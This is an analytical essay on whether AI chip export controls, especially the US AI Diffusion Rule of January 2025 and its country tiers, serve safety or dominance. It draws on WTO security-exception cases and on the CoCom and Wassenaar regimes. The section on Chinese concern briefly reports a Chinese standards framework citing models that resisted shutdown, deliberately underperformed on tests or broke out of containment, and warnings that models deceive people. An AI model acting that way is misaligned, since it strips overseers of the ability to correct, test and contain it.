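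Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang made a related case in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They compared AI chips to fissile material and wanted governments to track the chips so that terrorists and rogue states could not get enough to be dangerous. But they didn't propose an American monopoly, and the small group of powers they had in mind included China. They expected rivals to sabotage any state's bid for a monopoly, and thought that the United States and China shared an interest in keeping dangerous AI capabilities from terrorists.

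Events in September 2026 gave the argument some support. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another. It is hard to imagine dozens of companies doing that in a day. But endorsing a slowdown is much easier than carrying one out, as *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) emphasized a few days later. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger.

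Export controls don't restrict American companies, so they didn't reduce the number of leading American companies to four. They can only keep Chinese labs far enough behind that the four could slow down for a while without losing their lead. With a lead of six to nine months, the four could stop completely for about that long before they needed Chinese developers to stop too.

Anthropic thinks Beijing would be most willing to cooperate on safety if the United States had a large advantage. But Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argues in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026) that if governments treat every advance in AI as a gain for one side and a loss for the other, safety cooperation becomes politically difficult just when they need it most.

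In September 2026, the US and Chinese governments set up a dialogue and an incident channel despite the controls, and while the American lead was only a matter of months. This is evidence against strong versions of both claims. Xiao also reports that unofficial talks between Chinese and American experts have continued, including on loss of control.

### Chinese concern about losing control

Several Chinese institutions describe the danger of AI in much the same terms as American ones, whereas one would expect them to dismiss it if AI safety were just an American excuse for holding others back. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California group that campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, collects examples in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in July 2026 that countries must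 "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

TC260, the committee that sets China's cybersecurity and AI standards, was more specific that September. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* said AI showed a self-accelerating trend toward improving itself, and warned that the technology's speed and direction might exceed human control. It listed disobedience and deception among the risks, and covered industry reports of models that resisted shutdown, deliberately underperformed on tests or broke out of containment. Astral Codex Ten's claim that "the Chinese don't really believe in" self-improving AI or superintelligence now looks wrong, or at least out of date.

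Some leaders of China's AI safety institute go further. Computer scientist Andrew Yao warned in 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people" and asked for attention to existential risks. His colleague Yi Zeng signed both the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments and the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

MIRI chose statements that suit its campaign, and a speech commits a government to very little. Chinese labs have published few safety tests, which suggests that concern among Chinese leaders has had a limited effect on practice. Chinese concern is also not fully independent of American concern, since some of the best-known reports of models resisting shutdown or deceiving their testers come from American researchers.

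Still, a standards committee writing for Chinese companies gains nothing by supporting an American pretext, so the framework is good evidence that people with strong reasons to distrust Washington have examined the danger and found it credible. This weakens the claim that Americans invented the danger to justify their dominance. It is a weaker answer to the charge that safety arguments legitimize that dominance, because a real danger can make an unfair arrangement look acceptable at least as well as an imaginary one.

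Chinese concern about AI doesn't justify control by Washington alone, either. Xi wants a "consensus-based global governance framework", and other Chinese officials have named the United Nations as the place to build it. If Beijing thought the danger was imaginary, Washington could say that no agreement was possible and that its own controls were the only protection available. But China's standards body is writing about models that resist shutdown, so Washington has to show that China wouldn't keep an agreement, or explain why it hasn't tried harder to reach one.

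## How can a safety-motivated control be told from a dominance-motivated one?

The details of a rule restricting AI chips are better evidence of its purpose than the speeches that accompany it. A government that wants to prevent a catastrophe and one that wants to stay ahead of its rivals might both restrict chips and call the restriction a safety measure, but they would probably write different rules. A government worried about catastrophe cares how much danger a buyer creates, which depends on what the buyer can build and how carefully it works. A government that wants to stay ahead cares about its rank, which it can improve by holding back even a perfectly careful rival.

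### Eight questions about a control

| Question | Expected if the aim is safety | Expected if the aim is dominance |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the control? | A dangerous capability, whoever has it | The buyer's nationality |
| What sets the threshold? | The level at which serious harm becomes likely | The lead the government wants to keep |
| Do the government's own companies have equal duties? | Yes | No, or much lighter ones |
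| Can a buyer earn access through safeguards? | Yes, on published terms | No, or only by depending more on the government's suppliers |
| Can a buyer get access for money or unrelated concessions? | No, because payment doesn't reduce the danger | Yes, if the price is good |
| Would the government accept a narrower measure that protected people equally well? | Yes | No, because breadth is part of the benefit |
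| Can outsiders check the reasons and appeal? | Yes, as far as secrecy allows | No, because discretion is useful |
| What leads to revisions? | New evidence about the danger | A rival catching up |

None of these answers is conclusive. A government may restrict chips by country because it has good reason to think that one state would use AI to attack it and another wouldn't. Keeping weapons from a likely enemy is a separate aim from both AI safety and dominance. A list of restricted countries is stronger evidence of a dominance motive if it includes friendly countries whose developers have good safeguards and no record of smuggling.

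Thresholds can be set according to risk. Sastry and colleagues point out that the 2023 US executive order on AI set a reporting threshold a thousand times lower for models trained on biological sequence data than for other models, because such models might help someone design a biological weapon. A desire to stay ahead commercially wouldn't explain that difference.

A threshold that moves is harder to interpret. If the danger is a fixed capability, the threshold should fall as algorithms improve. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues for governing the moving frontier, because whoever has the most compute can use it to build defenses against older capabilities. On that view, the threshold should rise. But a government that only wanted to stay ahead would also raise it, selling its rivals whatever it had outgrown. To tell the two motives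 apart, one would ask officials which capability the threshold blocks and what defenses exist against the capabilities it now lets through.

Ball thinks it would be "senseless" to deny compute to the domestic economy. He is probably right, but a government could still hold its own companies to the same safety testing and security requirements as foreign ones. Export controls apply only to exports, so judging the motive behind them requires checking whether some other law covers the same danger at home.

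Some proposals would let buyers earn access to chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes an agreement under which chips would go only to countries that regulate frontier AI effectively. It predicts that the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia would resent being excluded until they met that standard. It also says that a "compute haven" with weak rules would undercut the exporting countries' competitiveness as well as their security, so even this design gives exporters a commercial reason to be strict. With the auditable chips that Gomes wants, such conditions would still apply wherever the chips went.

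A broad ban can also be the narrowest measure that works. Ansari notes that export controls rely on the ability to verify how buyers use chips, detect diversion, and stop buyers from renting compute or combining many weaker chips, but don't provide that ability. A government that can't tell a hospital's computing from an army's may have to refuse both. Once a reliable check exists, whether the government keeps the ban is better evidence of its motive, because a government that cared only about safety would then have little reason to keep it.

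### Five limits on compute governance

Sastry and colleagues proposed five limits to reduce the harm that compute governance might do:

- Leave out small-scale computing and chips not meant for AI.
- Use methods that protect privacy, such as a check that reveals only whether a computation followed the rules.
- Use compute controls only against harms that justify prevention in advance, such as those too large for anyone to compensate afterwards.
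- Review the controlled technologies and thresholds at least once a year.
- Write safeguards into the controls, preferably by statute, including limits on what regulators can demand and ways to challenge their decisions.

The most useful limit for judging a control's purpose is the one that allows prevention only for harms nobody could compensate for. An engineered epidemic is such a harm, but a smaller national lead in AI is not, unless one argues that losing the lead would itself cause a catastrophe. A government that accepted this limit would have to make that argument openly to justify a control meant to protect its lead.

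Exempting small-scale computing is much weaker evidence of a control's purpose, because a government gives up almost nothing by doing so. The researchers estimate that fewer than 1 in 400,000 of the chips made in 2022 were high-end AI chips for data centers. Yearly review is also consistent with both aims. Sastry and colleagues want reviews to loosen rules that have become too strict and tighten those that have become too loose, so a record of changes in only one direction would be some evidence against a safety motive.

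The procedural examples, which include public comment, internal inspectors and judicial review, are mostly for domestic use. A rule could meet all five limits and still leave a company in Jakarta without an independent body to appeal to.

### Good faith in trade law

Governments have disagreed for decades about when a security claim excuses a trade restriction. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods, lets a member take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain circumstances. These include war, another "emergency in international relations", and trade that supplies a military.

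Czechoslovakia tested the exception in 1949 by challenging US export licensing aimed particularly at Eastern Europe. It warned that the exception would have no limit if practically anything could count as "war potential". The members voted 17 to 1 for the United States without examining whether the licensing was discriminatory (Jaffe, 2026, *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*).

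A panel of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which now administers the treaty, first ruled on the exception 70 years later. The ruling, the WTO's *Russia* (2019), concerned Russian restrictions on Ukrainian goods crossing Russia by road and rail to Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic. Russia argued that the panel had no power to review a security claim. The panel disagreed and reasoned as follows:

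1. The panel decides for itself whether there was an emergency. Here there was, since the UN General Assembly had recognized an armed conflict.
2. A government may generally define its own essential security interests, but it must do so in good faith. It can't simply re-label trade interests as security interests.
3. The further the emergency is from armed conflict, the more precisely the government must say what it is protecting.
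4. The restrictions must be at least plausible as protection for those interests.
5. If they are, the government decides whether they are necessary.

Russia won, even though the evidence showed that it had imposed some of the restrictions in direct response to Ukraine's trade agreement with the European Union. The panel thought the agreement could not reasonably be separated from the conflict. *Separating the Political from the Economic*, an analysis of the case, found "obvious economic motivations" for the restrictions. Good faith in this sense is easy to establish, because a government can have mixed motives as long as the security motive is believable.

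Governments sometimes fail the test. In 2020 a WTO panel applied the same standard to Saudi Arabia, which had made it hard for Qataris to defend their intellectual property in Saudi courts and had refused to prosecute a broadcaster that pirated Qatari television. By Jaffe's account, the panel excused the court obstacles but not the refusal to prosecute, which had no plausible connection to protecting Saudis from terrorism. Both measures came from the same government during the same emergency, so the panel could distinguish them only by what each one did.

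China brought its own WTO case against the US chip controls in December 2022, two months after they began. It alleges that the controls treat China worse than other WTO members, unlawfully restrict exports, and misuse the security exception to preserve American "leadership", a word China took from the US export-control statute. The United States replied that national security is a political matter "not susceptible to review" by the WTO. China has expanded its complaint three times, most recently in January 2025, but the case had not gone to a panel when Jaffe's article appeared in 2026.

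Jaffe considers the merits a close call. In 2022, WTO panels ruled against US tariffs on steel and aluminum and US labeling rules for goods from Hong Kong, because the United States had not shown a serious enough emergency. Jaffe therefore expects Washington to do better by arguing that the chip controls keep supplies from a foreign military, and cites reporting that the Chinese military has obtained Nvidia chips. No panel has yet settled how far that part of the exception reaches. A ruling might have little effect, because the losing side can appeal to a body that has no judges to hear the case. The United States has blocked their selection 100 times, according to Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*.

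A government that restricted chips to prevent an AI catastrophe, rather than for military reasons, might rely on Article XX of the GATT, which covers measures necessary to protect human life. It would face a harder test than a government with a military justification, because a panel can decide for itself whether the measure is necessary and whether a less restrictive one would do. Article XX also forbids arbitrary discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail.

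Article XX also has a clause on conserving natural resources, which requires restrictions at home as well as on exports. China lost a case partly on that ground in 2014. It had defended its export quotas on rare earths as conservation, but the panel concluded that they served industrial policy because its foreign and domestic restrictions together favored Chinese manufacturers. The same reasoning would work well for a chip control defended on safety grounds. If the government left domestic developers free to do what it called dangerous abroad, a panel could infer the control's purpose without seeing internal government documents.

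### CoCom and Wassenaar

The United States and its allies have run two general regimes to control exports with both civilian and military uses. In 1949 they formed the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep militarily useful goods from communist countries. It had 17 members when it closed in 1994. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Military Technology and Conventional Weapons Export Controls* (2006), CoCom decided by consensus, which effectively gave every member a veto over the others' exports, and the United States was the member most likely to use it. CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began in 1996 and has 42 members, according to the Arms Control Association.

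Wassenaar's rules look more like those of a safety regime. Its founding document says that it is not directed against any state or group of states. Members control the items on an agreed list, which they revise regularly. A country can qualify by having adequate export controls, following the main non-proliferation arrangements, and acting responsibly toward Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea. Even Russia, the heir to CoCom's main target, joined after promising in 1995 not to sign new arms contracts with Iran. Russia made that promise to gain entry, but it was more a safeguard than a favor to the members, because it reduced the danger that the arrangement was meant to address.

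There was some politics behind the neutral wording. The US had wanted to name Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea as targets, while most other governments preferred a general objective. The founders didn't invite China, partly because of its weapons exports to Iran and Pakistan.

Wassenaar is also weaker than CoCom. Each government decides for itself what to license, and it may sell what another member has refused to sell, although for sensitive goods it has to tell the others within 60 days. The United States proposed a ban on such undercutting in 1999, but Russia and Ukraine reportedly blocked it. The National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest* reports a wide belief that some CoCom members were also less strict than others, so that a buyer refused an American product might get a similar one elsewhere. But a CoCom member could at least object before a sale. A government that sincerely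 feared a catastrophe might therefore prefer a small group with vetoes, so choosing one doesn't prove a wish to dominate.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a regime for AI chips similar to the Wassenaar Arrangement. A council under the G7, the OECD or the UN would set the rules, and national governments would enforce them. Violators could lose their export privileges, which would make the regime stronger than Wassenaar. The choice of host matters because Brazil and India belong to the UN but not to the G7 or the OECD. Under the proposal, the quantities each country may buy should reflect "safety, geopolitical, and developmental considerations", so the regime would combine safety with other aims by design.

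### How the evidence adds up

Suppose someone thinks a chip control is equally likely to be motivated by safety or by dominance, and then learns four facts about it. The numbers in this example are invented.

| What the person learns | Probability if the aim is safety | Probability if the aim is dominance | Ratio (dominance to safety) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The control names particular countries | 0.40 | 0.80 | 2 |
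| It exempts domestic companies | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.8 |
| Officials have sold an exemption for money | 0.05 | 0.30 | 6 |
| Officials revise the thresholds yearly, using published safety tests | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1/3 |

The odds of dominance to safety start at 1 to 1, and each fact multiplies them by its ratio:

2 × 1.8 × 6 × 1/3 = 7.2.

Odds of 7.2 to 1 mean a probability of about 88% that the aim is dominance. The sale of an exemption affects this result most. If the person had instead learned that officials had never sold one, the ratio for that fact would have been 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74, and the probability of dominance would have been 47%.

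Multiplying this way assumes that the facts are independent once the aim is known, but two of these aren't. Export controls commonly name destinations and almost by definition leave domestic companies alone, so counting both facts in full counts much the same evidence twice. Treating them as one fact with a ratio of 2 lowers the result to 80%.

People will also disagree about the numbers. Someone who thinks even a safety-minded government would sell an exemption 15% of the time, perhaps because it is short of money, gets 71% from the original four facts. If people write their numbers down, they can at least see that they disagree about the sale and not about the country list.

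The example also includes only two aims, safety and dominance. A government with a military aim would probably choose the same country list and domestic exemption, even if it didn't want to dominate AI. If a later government sold the exemption, the sale is better evidence about that government than about the one that wrote the rule.

### Why design and effect are easier to judge than motive

A US export rule involves several agencies, the White House and often Congress, and the people in them want different things. Even the general purpose of such rules is mixed. *The Unsettled Governance of the Dual-Use Items under Article XXI(b)(ii) GATT*, a legal study, describes controls on goods with both civilian and military uses as a way to protect a state's "national security and global leadership".

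Even if officials were completely honest about their motives, that wouldn't settle the question. Those who believe, as Leopold Aschenbrenner does, that the world is safest with the United States in the lead would truthfully call safety their motive for a rule designed to preserve dominance. Since both aims lead them to much the same rule, it makes little sense to ask which one is real. But one can still ask whether the rule makes people safer, and whether another rule would do so while giving one country less power over the rest.

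Anyone can check a published rule's thresholds and exemptions and whether it allows appeals. The rule's effects are harder to judge because researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it, and the US government keeps most license applications confidential. Researchers can still count data centers and compare prices, whereas officials' private reasons may stay secret for decades.

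A control's design also binds foreign buyers, whoever is in office. Critics who find that a rule has no appeals process can ask for one, but if they show only that an official had bad motives, all they can ask for is a different official.

A control's effects matter as well as its design, because neutral wording can mislead. A threshold that doesn't mention nationality might still restrict only one country's companies if no others are near it. The design also can't show whether people supported the rule because of safety arguments.

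Motive still helps predict what a government will do, since one that wants dominance will probably bend even a fair rule when it gets the chance. But people who suspect such a motive don't have to prove it. They can ask for safeguards that the government couldn't easily remove later, such as a treaty, or a signing key that it could use only with other countries' consent.

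## What did the AI Diffusion Rule's country tiers show?

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 divided the world into three groups of countries. It was probably the first US chip rule that officials defended largely by warning about dangerous AI. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had given military and human rights reasons for its controls. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) warned that AI could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons cheaply, and that a terrorist group that obtained a leading model's weights might keep all of the model's abilities permanently. If safety arguments make US power over chips look acceptable, this rule is the most likely place to see that effect.

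### How many chips each country could get

BIS required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, then made exceptions. Eighteen allies kept almost unrestricted access: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. A company based in one of them mainly had to certify that it would not pass the chips on or rent them out for certain purposes. BIS kept its presumption of denial for Macau and for countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. Every other country, including Switzerland and Kenya, was in the middle tier.

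BIS would normally approve licences for a middle-tier country until the chips licensed since the start of 2025 reached 790,000,000 TPP, and would then refuse them. An H100 scores about 15,800 TPP, so the cap was

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100-equivalents.

That matches the White House figure MeriTalk reported. The cap was a total through 2027, not an annual limit, and newer chips would have used it up faster. Nvidia's B200 performs about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second without sparsity, which gives it a TPP of 36,000. A country could have had only about 22,000 B200s.

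Several routes led around the cap.

| Route into a middle-tier country | Limit in TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, without a licence | 26.9 million per buyer per year | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences | 790 million per country through 2027 | 50,000 |
| Ordinary licences, after assurances from the country's government | Up to 1.58 billion per country through 2027 | 100,000 |
| National validated end user | From 633 million in early 2025 to 5.06 billion in 2027, per company and country | 40,000 to 320,000 |
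| Universal validated end user | 7% of the company's computing power in any one country, 25% in all of them | Depends on the company |

Small orders did not count toward the cap, so thirty unrelated universities and companies could have imported as many chips in one year as the cap allowed in three. This exemption makes more sense if officials were worried about large clusters, which a developer needs to train a leading model, than if they wanted to keep a country short of computing power.

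A company that wanted more chips could apply to become a validated end user, a buyer that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had vetted in advance. Chips going to validated end users did not count toward the country's cap either, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*.

Only companies headquartered in the United States or the 18 allies could get universal status, which let them build data centers in most of the world with a single authorization. An American company with this status had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States. It could put up to 25% in the middle tier, but no more than 7% in any one country there, so it would have needed at least four countries to use its full allowance. A French company had the same middle-tier limits but could keep everything else in France.

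Companies from middle-tier countries could get national status, one country at a time. An Emirati company with this status could have had 320,000 H100-equivalents in the Emirates by 2027. An American company using the universal route would have needed more than 4.5 million in total to put that many there. So the limits did not simply favor American cloud companies over local ones, though the local company faced more scrutiny. It had to give BIS a list of its customers and explain how it could show that its chips had not left the country, for example through the kind of location check that Congress was soon debating.

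Finally, BIS could raise a country's cap by up to 100% if its government promised to protect the chips in line with US national security interests. BIS did not specify what the promise had to contain, and no country was listed as having made one when the rule came out.

### What companies had to do

Validated companies accepted many security conditions. Their data centers needed round-the-clock guards or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time, and the server areas could not have windows. An accredited outside assessor had to certify their cybersecurity every year. Companies had to screen staff, plan for the possible seizure of the chips, and report twice a year how many chips they had and where. They also had to make sure nobody used the chips for censorship or unlawful surveillance.

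Many of these conditions would make little sense if the aim were only to stay ahead. The rules on storing model weights are the clearest case. A company had to keep the most advanced weights on machines that no other organization used, and limit how fast data could leave through every connection to them. If someone could copy the weights through a connection within six months, the company had to restrict that connection to a narrow, reviewed interface. These were precautions against theft, and they applied to American companies' foreign data centers as well as to foreign companies.

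Unlike the other conditions, one required a validated company to end its dependence on advanced AI chips and networking equipment from companies based in China or other embargoed countries. Officials could reasonably fear that Chinese equipment would give Beijing access to the company's systems. But the condition would also have limited anyone who wanted to build on a large scale to American suppliers or their few competitors in allied countries. A Malaysian company that kept its Huawei servers in a separate building, connected to nothing else, would apparently still have failed to meet the condition.

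### Controls on model weights

BIS also controlled model weights for the first time. The control covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if they were trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. No existing model met that threshold when the rule came out, according to *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (Winter-Levy, 2025). Officials chose that threshold because they expected the next generation of models to make it significantly easier to develop weapons and carry out cyberattacks, and because weaker models were already available worldwide.

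BIS would presumptively refuse licences to send such weights to companies from outside the allied group. Companies headquartered within it could store weights in most countries if they met the security conditions. The control also covered foreign models trained outside the United States on chips subject to US rules.

The rule exempted open-weight models. BIS reasoned that no open model had yet crossed the threshold, and that for the time being the benefits of open models, including for safety research, outweighed their risks. It also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open one, since people would have little reason to steal a model when they could download a better one. The threshold would therefore have risen as open models improved, and BIS gave a good safety reason for letting it rise.

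The exemption weakens the safety case. A terrorist group can use a published model as easily as a stolen one, and the rule put no limit on how powerful a published model could be. BIS promised only continued monitoring. But a government seeking dominance would have had even more reason than one concerned with safety to stop American companies from giving away their best models. The most likely explanation for the exemption is that BIS doesn't normally control published technology and did not want a fight over doing so.

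The limit on training is harder to defend. A validated company needed separate permission from BIS to train a model above the threshold in a middle-tier country, or to rent out chips to a middle-tier company for that purpose. A Brazilian company could meet every security condition and get more than 300,000 H100-equivalents, but it would still need that permission to train the most advanced models. It could fine-tune an existing model within limits, and its customers could use American models over the internet.

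### Misuse and American rails

BIS made the argument for buying time in an official document, where it said it expected the rule to allow "a fuller understanding of the risks posed by each generation of AI models" before the most advanced weights and largest clusters spread. But the case for restricting exports rested mostly on the risks of misuse and theft.

BIS wrote that national security required the United States to keep its technological lead in AI, but it used this mainly to justify exceptions. It thought American developers might need to build clusters and store models abroad to serve foreign customers.

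Publicly, however, the White House used a fact sheet released with the rule, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), to promise stronger American and allied leadership "while keeping frontier training at home". Mintz (2025), a law firm, quotes another line from the fact sheet, that it was essential for "the world’s AI" to run "on American rails".

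Keeping AI training in the United States can be a safety measure. BIS believed that sending advanced models or chips to any foreign country, even to a vetted company in an allied one, raised the risk of theft. It is much harder to give a safety reason for having the world's AI run on American rails, because a secure Japanese or European data center would protect a model equally well. The fact sheet therefore gives critics clearer evidence than the rule does that US officials used one policy for both safety and dominance.

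### The rule against the eight questions

The eight questions for telling a safety motive from a dominance motive give mixed answers.

| Question | What the rule did | Reading it favors |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the control? | Large orders and powerful models, but also the buyer's location and home country | Mixed |
| What sets the threshold? | For weights, the point where officials expected much greater danger; for validated companies' chips, a year's lag behind the frontier | Safety for weights, unclear for chips |
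| Do the government's own companies have equal duties? | Yes in data centers abroad, no at home | Mixed |
| Can a buyer earn access through safeguards? | Yes for chips, on published terms; not for training the most advanced models | Mostly safety |
| Can a buyer get access for money or unrelated concessions? | The rule set no price, but left the governments' assurances vague | Unclear |
| Would the government accept a narrower measure? | It spared small orders, open models and online access, but kept caps on top of security conditions | Mixed |
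| Can outsiders check the reasons and appeal? | BIS published its general reasoning and asked for comments, but did not explain individual countries' placement or create an independent appeal | Leans toward dominance |
| What leads to revisions? | Yearly reviews of the chip limits, citing security needs, geopolitics and the industry | Unclear |

The threshold for validated companies' chips shows how difficult it can be to separate a safety motive from the pursuit of dominance. BIS set these companies' allowances at clusters "approximately 12 months, or one generation, behind" what it thought the most advanced models would need. Officials could have chosen that lag to keep the United States and its allies a year ahead, or to have a year to study each generation of models before others could build them. Whether the leaders then used the year for safety would have been better evidence of motive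 than the design alone, but the rule did not require them to.

The forecasts behind the allowances were also too low. If the allowances were set a year behind leading developers' needs, BIS expected a leading developer to need about 320,000 H100-equivalents in late 2026, the amount a validated company could have in 2027. By Epoch AI's estimates, SpaceX's Colossus 2 alone now has more than a million. The comparison is rough, because a large site may not use all its chips for one model. But unless officials had raised the allowances at a yearly review, the gap would probably have grown well beyond a year, whatever they had intended.

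The case for reading the rule as a safety measure weakened within a week of its release. When BIS issued the rule, President Biden's 2023 executive order still required American developers to report models above the rule's threshold. That duty was much lighter than a licence requirement, but it meant the government was at least watching for the same danger at home. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January. Had the rule taken full effect in May, a developer in California would have needed a licence to send a closed model above the threshold to Warsaw, but would have had no federal duty to report it.

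### Why Poland and not Germany?

The top tier included ten of the European Union's 27 members, but not Poland, Portugal, Austria or Greece, among others. Of NATO's 32 members, 19 were in the middle tier. BIS gave two tests for the top tier. A government had to have taken measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technology, and the country needed an "ecosystem" in which companies would use AI to advance interests the country shared with the United States.

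The best safety explanation for Poland's position comes from the first test, which concerns security. Licensing depends on how well officials check where the chips go, and some countries' export-control agencies have more experience than others. Each additional country with unrestricted access gives shell companies another place to buy chips for China. With limited staff, BIS might sensibly start with a short list of unrestricted countries and add to it.

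The European single market weakens this explanation, though, because goods move from Germany to Poland without customs checks. If the cap was meant to stop Polish companies from diverting chips, a dishonest buyer could have avoided it by taking delivery in Berlin and driving the chips across the border. That would have broken US law, but so would smuggling them to China. The cap protected nobody if Polish companies weren't especially likely to divert chips.

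The risk that a hostile army would seize the chips doesn't explain the list either. The top tier included Taiwan and Finland, which shares a border of more than 1,300 kilometers with Russia, but not Portugal, one of the European countries farthest from Russia.

The list more closely matches what the United States needed from each government. Winter-Levy describes the top tier as America's closest intelligence partners, close NATO allies, and countries with key roles in the AI supply chain, such as Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan. Washington could not enforce its controls without the countries that make the chips and the machines for making them. A supporter could say the tiers made the rule enforceable, since a rule that drove the Dutch away would not have protected anyone. To the Polish government, they would look more like a reward for bargaining power. Both descriptions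 may be accurate, but they fit some countries poorly. New Zealand was in the top tier without an important place in the chip supply chain, while Israel, which has one of Nvidia's largest engineering centers, was in the middle tier.

BIS's second test is whether companies in a country will use AI to advance American interests. That is weak evidence of whether they will keep a model safe, so the test doesn't support the safety reading.

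### A company's home country

The limits depended on where a company was headquartered as well as where it operated. An Indian company's subsidiary in Germany could not use the exception for German companies, because India was in the middle tier.

Officials had a real problem to solve. BIS cited reports that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy chips they could not get at home. A parent company can order its subsidiary to move chips or share access to them, and the parent's government may be able to force the parent to give that order. If BIS had looked only at where chips were delivered, a company from any country could have avoided the limits on that country by opening an office in Dublin.

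That is a strong reason to look at Chinese ownership, but less so for Swiss ownership. The rule already dealt with Chinese influence directly, by requiring validated companies to disclose investors, debts and joint ventures linked to embargoed countries. BIS could have applied these checks to every company and otherwise ignored its home country. According to the White House, companies with national status had to meet "the same security requirements" as those with universal status. This makes the distinction between them probably the hardest part of the rule to explain by safety, since a Swiss company and a Swedish one could have had equally secure data centers and equally clean ownership, and only the Swedish one could have expanded across the world with a single authorization.

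The percentage limits in the universal route have a similar weakness. A company with a million H100-equivalents could put 70,000 in Poland, while one with 100,000 could put only 7,000 there, even though the larger cluster is more useful for training a dangerous model or stealing one. The limits do make sense as a way to keep most of each company's computing power in the United States and allied countries.

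Officials may have favored allied governments because they trusted them to cooperate in a crisis, which a security audit can't guarantee. The tiers therefore don't prove that officials wanted dominance for its own sake. But this reason depends on alliances, and it would leave Brazil or Indonesia in the middle tier however careful their companies became.

### Reactions abroad

Most governments had little reason to care about the cap at first. Winter-Levy expected the rule to have a limited effect on most countries, because only a few had both the ambition and the means to build very large AI data centers. He also warned that the rule might reinforce the belief that the United States wanted to entrench its technology companies while "riding roughshod" over other countries' autonomy.

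Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič of the European Commission objected at once. They said in a joint statement that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and that all its members should be able to buy American chips without limits. They accepted that AI could be dangerous but disputed that selling chips to Europeans was. If the rule's safety language was meant to make the caps acceptable to friendly countries, it did not persuade these two officials.

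India took a more practical approach. In February 2025 Prime Minister Narendra Modi and President Trump announced that their governments would work with companies on a plan for large-scale American AI infrastructure in India, which would also cover the obstacles to building it. A government that saw American chips mainly as a form of domination would not have asked for more of them. But India had no good alternative, so its support for the plan doesn't show that it thought the cap was fair.

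### The fight among Americans

Nvidia and Oracle lobbied hard against the rule. Winter-Levy quotes Oracle calling it "by far history’s worst government technology idea". Both companies stood to lose sales, but they also made a strategic argument, predicting that caps and paperwork would lead middle-tier countries to turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei and Alibaba. *Policy Highlights, Week of January 13, 2025* (Makaryan, 2025) reports that Daniel Castro, director of the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, also thought the rule threatened US leadership in AI.

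Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, agreed in February that the caps would send customers to China. He proposed keeping the security standards for data centers and dropping the numerical limits on middle-tier countries. A seller of cloud services would prefer that, but it is also close to what a government would do if it cared only about safety and believed that its security standards worked. A cautious official could reply that no standard is perfect and that caps limit the damage when one fails.

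The rule's supporters included the House committee on competition with China and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who praised its approach in the *Wall Street Journal* with Matt Pottinger, a former Trump adviser. So people who feared AI and people who feared China were again on the same side. Much of the public argument was about American leadership, and the people who wanted to get rid of the rule were no less attached to American dominance than those who wrote it. Opponents said the rule would weaken American leadership, and officials said it would protect it.

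Biden officials responded to the prediction about China by saying they had found no evidence that Chinese companies could export AI chips in large numbers. Huawei did not appear to have built any data centers abroad with its own advanced AI chips, and China was still importing and smuggling Western ones. Their assessment has held up reasonably well so far, since Huawei still makes far fewer chips than Nvidia.

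An episode in Malaysia suggests that both sides were partly right. In May 2025 a deputy minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced that the country would deploy 3,000 of Huawei's AI chips by 2026, then withdrew the remarks a day later. Someone in Malaysia was evidently interested in a Chinese alternative. But 3,000 chips is 6% of the number the cap would have allowed Malaysia to buy under American licences, and Huawei's chips are weaker than Nvidia's.

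### The decision not to enforce

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but two days before that deadline BIS told its enforcement officials not to enforce it. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, the agency also promised a formal rescission and a replacement. In August 2026, CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* still showed the security conditions for data centers among the current regulations. BIS rescinded most of the rule only in November 2026, through its new rule on remote access to chips.

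BIS's two main reasons were that the rule would have stifled American innovation with burdensome requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". In giving the second reason, BIS conceded part of what European critics had said. Neither reason was that the misuse risks were imaginary or that some other measure would deal with them.

The Trump administration could have taken Smith's advice and kept the security conditions without the caps. Instead, it stopped enforcing the whole rule at once, including the controls on model weights, which were the part most plausibly about safety and caused the least trouble abroad. This is fairly good evidence about the priorities of the officials who dropped the rule, but not about those of the officials who wrote it, who had left office four months earlier.

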